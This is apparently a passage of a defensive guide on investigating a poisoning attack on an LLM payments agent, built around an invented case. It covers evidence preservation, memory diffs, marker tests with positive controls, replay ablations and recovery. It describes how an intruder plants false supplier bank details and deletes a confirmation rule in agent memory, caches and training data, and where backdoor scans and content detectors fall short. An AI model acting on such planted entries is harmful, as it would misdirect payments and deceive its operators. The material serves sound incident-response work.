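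| Data lineage | No recorded path leads from the suspect session to the checkpoint | Data that nobody recorded, and poison from other sources |
| Comparison with an earlier checkpoint | Both behave alike on the tasks tested | Triggers and tasks outside the test, and poison older than both |
| Retraining without the suspect data | The suspect data made no measurable difference to the behaviour tested | Other behaviour, and poison in the remaining data |
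| Backdoor scan | The scanner found no trigger of the kinds it can detect | Triggers based on meaning or on several phrases, larger models, and attackers who trained against the scanner |

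## How to investigate a suspected poisoning attempt

Memory, caches and weights need different tests, and a careless test of one can destroy evidence about another. The following hypothetical case shows how to order the work to avoid this.

A company runs its payments agent on an open-weight model that it hosts itself. It uses separate accounts for the orchestration layer, the model server and training. Once a month it fine-tunes the model on the agent's sessions. At 15:00 one Wednesday, an administrator discovers that an intruder is using a stolen password to control the orchestration layer's server, and disconnects the server from the network. The company moves the agent to a spare server, which uses the same memory store and semantic cache. At 16:20 the agent proposes a payment to an unfamiliar account, and a clerk stops the payment.

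The intruder has lost access to the orchestration layer by then, so the proposal probably came from something they left behind. The company switches the agent off at 16:30 and has to work out which stores the intruder affected.

### Copy first, then stop the spread

The investigators start by copying whatever will disappear soonest, before anyone resets or reinstalls anything. The company's semantic cache deletes answers after 24 hours, so they copy it before the memory database. The KV cache exists only in the model server's working memory, so it was lost when an engineer restarted that server at 15:10 as a precaution. The restart may have removed some poison, but nobody can now find out what the cache held.

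*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends starting with containment by revoking the agent's credentials, blocking outgoing connections, stopping agents from synchronising with each other and making shared storage read-only. These steps are compatible with preserving evidence because none of them erases stored data. Disconnecting a server also preserves the contents of its working memory, which would be lost if it were switched off.

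The company also pauses all memory writes and the intake of new training data. A background process that tidies memory overnight could merge a false note with a genuine one, or delete the original as a duplicate. Removing a session from the training queue takes minutes, but once a checkpoint has been trained on it, the company may have to retrain. The memory store also has to stay unchanged during the analysis. In MemAudit, Tan and colleagues delete nothing until they have scored every harmful event, because an early deletion could change the later scores.

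### When the intruder had access, and to what

The orchestration layer's own log shows the first suspicious login at 11:05, but the intruder could have edited that log. The company's login service, on a server the intruder couldn't access, logged the stolen password in use from 09:00. The firewall log shows connections to an unknown address from 09:02. The intruder therefore controlled the layer for six hours, about two hours longer than its own log indicates. Without the outside logs, the company would have to go back to when it last knew the server was clean, which might be weeks earlier.

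The exposure window for memory lasts seven and a half hours, ending at 16:30 rather than 15:00. The intruder could have copied the memory database's password and used it from another machine until the company revoked it.

Next, the investigators list every store the intruder could have reached in that time. The obvious ones are memory, caches, the training queue and the model registry. According to OWASP, MemoryTrap also reached the agent's hooks, which are scripts the agent software runs automatically at certain points. *Compositional Threat Analysis* adds startup prompts, tool descriptions and the indexes of retrieval databases. The list should also include saved conversations, because MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers instructions that stay in a conversation thread as well as those saved to memory.

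For each store, the investigators note which credential gives access, when the company revoked it, and when someone last made a copy that the intruder couldn't have changed.

### Comparing memory before and after

The company can compare its copy of the memory database from 02:00 on Wednesday, seven hours before the intrusion, with a new one from 16:30. Yang and colleagues use this kind of comparison in MemoryDojo to identify the first poisoned entries, including old entries that the memory system has rewritten.

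The two copies differ in 70 places: 58 new entries, nine edited ones and three deletions. According to the database's log, 11 of these changes were made before 09:00. For the other 59, the investigators look for a cause the intruder couldn't have invented, such as an email on the mail server or a request in the company's chat system. They find one for 52 of them.

Of the seven changes without a cause, four give new bank details for suppliers, one adds a claim that the finance director has approved payments without confirmation, and one looks harmless. A search for suspicious text would have missed the seventh, which deleted the agent's instruction to confirm new accounts by phone.

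The other 52 changes may also be poisoned, because the intruder could have altered a genuine email on its way to the model. The investigators compare each change with the original email and find one with an account number that isn't in the supplier's email. That brings the number of suspect changes to eight.

Comparing two copies of the database can't reveal an entry that the intruder added at 10:00 and removed at 14:00. The investigators therefore also check the database's write log, which shows no such entries.

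### Following the copies

The agent may have retrieved the false notes and written new ones based on them. The database logs each retrieval, and in 23 sessions the agent received a suspect entry or ran a search that would have returned the deleted note. The agent wrote six more memory entries in those sessions. In a later session, it retrieved one of the six and wrote another entry. That last entry was never retrieved, so the search of the memory store ends there, with 15 suspect changes in total.

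The same 23 sessions, and the one that followed, also left answers in the semantic cache and traces in the training queue. The investigators add all of these to the list, even those without a false account number, because a model can learn careless habits from those traces too.

If the database didn't log retrievals, the investigators would have to treat everything the agent wrote after 09:00 as a possible copy.

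### Non-interference

The comparison shows what changed on Wednesday, but the company also needs to know what the intruder could have changed, especially where it has no earlier copy to compare against.

Computer security has a strict definition of a store that an attacker can't affect. *AgentSecBench (2026)* summarises the classical form of non-interference, which asks whether changing a protected input, such as a secret, can affect an output that someone can observe. For poisoning, the question runs the other way, and untrusted input must not affect a protected store. If S(a, h) is the content of the store after a run with the attacker's inputs a and everything else h, the requirement is

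S(a, h) = S(a′, h)

for every pair of attacker inputs a and a′, and every h. If the model registry ends up different when only the attacker's inputs have changed, the attacker can affect it. One run isn't enough to show this, because the registry might have changed for some other reason.

This requirement suits the checkpoint files and the model registry, but not the agent's memory, which the orchestration layer is supposed to write to. Later work on information flow, which *AgentSecBench* also describes, allows flows that the operator has explicitly permitted. For example, the company could let the layer write to this agent's memory but not to another department's.

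It is difficult to change only one thing between test runs. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, ran the same agent through 400 attack tests and changed only the Python hash seed, a number that can affect the order in which a program lists items. The result changed in 59 tests because the new seed moved the attacker's tool to a different place in the list. With the seed unchanged, all 400 results were identical. A tester who overlooked the seed could easily have attributed those 59 changes to an attack or a defence.

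If some randomness remains, testers need to know how often the result changes when they repeat a run with identical inputs. Bounite and Iklassov call this rate the floor. A difference well above the floor is evidence of interference, but a difference at the floor doesn't rule it out. Suppose a false note reaches memory 50% of the time with one input and 60% with another. Two runs with the first input differ half the time (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). A run with the first input and a run with the second also differ half the time (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6). Testers would have to compare the two success rates over many runs to see the effect.

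### A marker test in staging

The company can test non-interference on a staging system, a copy of the real one without real money or customer data. The copy needs Wednesday's permissions, because the company has since tightened some of them.

1. The testers get the intruder's level of access, which is full control of the orchestration layer's server and every credential stored on it.
2. They record the contents of all the other stores.
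3. They invent a harmless marker, such as a supplier with a meaningless name that exists nowhere else. Each run and each route into a store gets a different one.
4. They try to get the marker into each store by every route they can find, including tool results, direct writes and old credentials.
5. They let the overnight processes run, because some stores change only then.
6. They search every store for the marker, and for rewritten versions of any facts attached to it.
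7. They repeat the run without the marker and compare the stores.

A search may find nothing because it is broken, so each store (weights, caches and memory) needs a positive control, which is an authorised action that should put a marker there. If the search misses that marker too, its failure to find poisoned data doesn't show that the store is clean.

| Store | Marker | Positive control |
|---|---|---|
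| Long-term memory | A fact about an invented supplier | A test user asks the agent to remember a second invented fact |
| Semantic cache | A code word as the answer to an invented question | The same user asks the question again and gets the code word |
| KV cache | A long, unique text that the server may reuse | The same account sends the text twice and the server reports reuse |
| Training queue | A session that mentions the invented supplier | The account that normally exports sessions submits a marked one |
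| Model registry | A label on a dummy model | The deployment account adds a label of its own |

*Beyond the Patch* (Garware, 2026) applies the same rule to security fixes in software for building agents. A test counts as "no violation observed" only if an authorised action succeeds in the same run; otherwise it is inconclusive. Each run also checks for a new random token, so a marker left over from an earlier run can't count as a new success. The main test gave the expected result in all 14 conditions Garware tried, 12 of which had deliberate faults such as a failed control or a leftover marker.

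The study also shows why testers should try several routes. PraisonAI, one of the frameworks, had a flaw that let untrusted input load local code. In version 4.6.31 the original attack no longer worked, but Garware could still load code through a second route, which the developers closed in version 4.6.32. A tester who repeated only the original attack could have concluded that the flaw was fixed. This was the only incomplete fix among six hand-picked flaws, so it is weak evidence of how common such fixes are.

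One part of Garware's rule is too cautious for an investigation. Under this rule, a result is inconclusive if the control fails, even when the tester sees a violation directly. Garware acknowledges that this can hide a real violation. If a tester's marker appears in the model registry, the layer can reach the registry, even if the control failed.

In the invented case, the company believed that the orchestration layer couldn't change the registry. The testers find an old deployment key in a backup folder on the layer's server, and the key still works. They can't write to the checkpoint files by any route they try, but the training account, used as the positive control, can.

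### Replaying the payment with memory and cache on and off

The staging test doesn't explain why the agent proposed the wrong payment at 16:20. To find out, the investigators replay that request on an isolated server with a dummy payment system. They use the copies of memory and the semantic cache from 16:30, and switch each one on and off. Every set-up gets the same prompt, checkpoint and list of 20 random seeds, with the KV cache off throughout:

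| Memory | Semantic cache | Wrong account proposed |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 19 of 20 |
| On | Off | 18 of 20 |
| Off | On | 6 of 20 |
| Off | Off | 0 of 20 |

Memory is clearly the main cause. The cache contributes too, but its effect shows only when memory is off. If the investigators had switched off the cache alone, they would have seen a fall from 19 to 18 and probably concluded that the cache was clean. They would then have repaired only the memory and left a false account number in the cache.

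Six wrong answers in 20 runs is a small number, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If the cache made no difference, all six would occur in the runs with the cache about 1% of the time.

Switching memory off also removes the agent's genuine notes, which could change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to poisoning. The investigators therefore run the request again with the 02:00 copy of memory and no cache, and the agent never proposes the wrong account. That result also makes the checkpoint an unlikely cause of this payment.

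### What 300 clean trials can show

Testing the checkpoint files in staging gives a yes-or-no answer, because file permissions don't depend on how the testers word a request. Filters and models, by contrast, may fail only occasionally.

The company's training intake has a filter that should reject any session with unconfirmed bank details. The testers submit 300 different sessions with such details, each containing a marker, and none reaches the queue. Ordinary marked sessions do reach it, so the search for markers works. The filter may still fail sometimes, and the testers need to estimate how often it could fail without their noticing.

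If the filter fails with probability p, independently each time, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the testers find the value of p at which a clean result would have a chance of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 trials the limit is 1%, because if the filter failed more often than that, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 trials. By the exact formula, the result of 0 of 20 in the replays is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

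The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the testers had written ten sessions and submitted each one 30 times. If the filter always treated the same session the same way, they would have run only ten trials, and the limit would be about 26%.

More seriously, the limit applies only to sessions like the ones they tested, and an intruder would look for wording that gets through. A backdoor in the weights is an extreme example, because it may respond to a phrase that occurs in one email out of a million. A random sample of 300 emails has about a 0.03% chance of including that phrase, so 300 normal answers are almost no evidence that the backdoor isn't there.

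### A verdict for each store

Some stores have clearly changed and need repair. For the others, the company chooses between three verdicts:

- **Unreachable** means that no credential or process available to the intruder could change the store. The staging test must have failed to change it while the positive control succeeded.
- **Reachable but found unchanged** means that the intruder could have changed the store, but a comparison with a trusted earlier copy shows no difference. A log that the intruder couldn't edit must also rule out a change that they later reversed.
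- **Undetermined** applies to everything else, including stores where the evidence is missing.

| Store | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint files | The testers couldn't write to them, the control worked, and the hashes match. The last training run ended nine days earlier | Unreachable |
| Model registry | The old key could change it, but its entries match the earlier copy and its own log shows no edits | Reachable but found unchanged |
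| Skill files | The layer can propose new ones, but the reviewer published none, and the files and publishing log show no changes | Reachable but found unchanged |
| Training queue | It accepted 180 sessions after 09:00, and the company has no independent record of everything in them | Undetermined |
| KV cache | The restart erased it before anyone made a copy | Undetermined |
| Hooks and settings on the layer's server | The company has no trusted copy from before 09:00 | Undetermined |
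| Long-term memory | The investigators found 15 suspect changes | Changed |
| Semantic cache | It produced the wrong account in replays without memory | Changed |

The verdict on the checkpoint files doesn't rule out poisoning from before the intrusion. A store marked "undetermined" may no longer be dangerous. The KV cache, for example, is empty now, but it may have affected answers before 15:10. The company can check the payments from those hours against its bank statement and supplier register. The hooks are more worrying, because a malicious script could still be on the server.

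### Recovery

The company first has to decide how much of the agent's memory to throw away. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, compared seven ways of cleaning a memory store that contained 30 poisoned entries. The score combines the share of poison removed (E), the share of useful memory kept (U) and resistance to the poison's return (R):

score = 2EU / (E + U) × R

For example, a method with E = 0.9, U = 0.6 and R = 0.9 scores 0.72 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65. Wiping the whole store scores zero because U is zero. Doing nothing also scores zero.

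Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored best, at 0.64, while detectors that look for suspicious content scored 0.036. No automatic method except wiping the store could remove a false instruction inside a genuine, trusted note, and Munirathinam recommends sending such notes to a person. The test is small and Munirathinam designed both the benchmark and the software, but the detectors' weak result agrees with what Dash and colleagues found for filters.

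Deleting memories by source could fail in this case, because the orchestration layer labels each memory with its source. An intruder who controlled that layer could have labelled a false note as the user's own words. The time of each write is more reliable because it comes from the database.

The company therefore proceeds as follows:

1. **Roll back memory.** It restores the 02:00 copy and adds the 11 changes from before 09:00. It then rebuilds the 44 later changes that raised no suspicion from the original emails and requests, instead of copying them across. The supplier's altered email gets the same treatment, which recovers the genuine information without the false account number.
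2. **Flush the caches.** It empties the semantic cache completely.
3. **Quarantine the traces.** It moves all 180 sessions out of the training queue and keeps them as evidence. This includes sessions from after 15:00, when the agent was still using the poisoned memory.
4. **Rebuild the layer and replace its credentials.** It reinstalls the server from a trusted source instead of trying to clean it. It revoked the old credentials at 16:30, but issues new ones only now, because a leftover script could have copied them. The old deployment key gets no replacement.
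5. **Retest.** It repeats the staging test with new markers and replays the 16:20 request.

The rollback assumes that the 02:00 copy is clean. The login records suggest that the intruder hadn't tampered with it, but a false email could have arrived the week before, so the company should also check the copy for suspect entries about bank details. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns against restoring a memory database without knowing where its contents came from, and against letting other agents copy old poisoned entries back into it. It also recommends keeping at least one backup where ordinary agents can't delete it.

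Telling the agent that the account number is wrong doesn't repair it, because the poisoned memory is still in the store. *From Storage to Steering (2026)* defines a relapse test, in which testers give the agent new, harmless tasks after the user has corrected it in the conversation, and check whether the bad behaviour returns while the poisoned memory remains. The company can run the same test after its clean-up, when the bad behaviour should not return.

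One good session isn't enough to show that the poison is gone. *Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends retesting after restarts, compaction, restored backups and synchronisation with other agents, since poison can return through any of them. It also distinguishes an agent that refuses a malicious instruction from an outside system that blocks the action. The agent's refusal is poor evidence when its memory is under suspicion. If the poison planted a false payment account, for example, the testers should also submit a transfer to that account directly to the payment service and confirm that the service rejects it.

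The agent then gets its permissions back gradually. It might start by reading invoices, then propose payments for a clerk to approve, and only later make payments by itself.

### Official guidance

OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) assumes no deep knowledge of generative AI. It broadly follows the incident-response lifecycle of NIST, the US standards institute, which runs from preparation through detection, analysis, containment, eradication and recovery to a final review. The guide has separate advice for attacks on AI systems, on supply chains and on outside model providers. The invented case fits this lifecycle, except that some containment has to come before most of the analysis. If the agent could still write to memory during the investigation, the investigators would have more copies to find each hour.

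MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, is more specific about memory. Its July 2026 version advises operators to record the source of every update, keep known good versions, quarantine or roll back suspicious entries, and watch for agents that repeatedly update their own memory. MITRE says content filters don't replace these measures, which fits Munirathinam's results.

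The tools MITRE lists include OWASP's Agent Memory Guard, whose content detectors are the ones that scored 0.036. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes other functions that would have been more useful to the company, including hashes that reveal tampering with protected entries and snapshots for rolling memory back.

MITRE's advice on memory covers preferences, summaries and chat history but not semantic or KV caches, so a company that followed it closely could still have left the false account number in the semantic cache. MITRE also advises red teams, groups that play the attacker with permission, to remove any accounts, altered data and lasting instructions they leave behind, and to test again after a fix. This advice doesn't include a positive control, so a team could follow it and still report a store as safe only because its search was broken.

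The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that organisations may be unable to prove how someone manipulated an AI system if they haven't logged prompts, tool calls, retrieved sources and plugin changes. The company in the invented case could trace the copies of the false notes only because its database was already logging retrievals when the intruder arrived.

Much of the advice on defending agents still lacks direct tests. In the literature that Truong-Le and colleagues reviewed, sources linked a safeguard to a particular attack 660 times, but directly assessed the safeguard against that attack in only 278 of those cases (42%).
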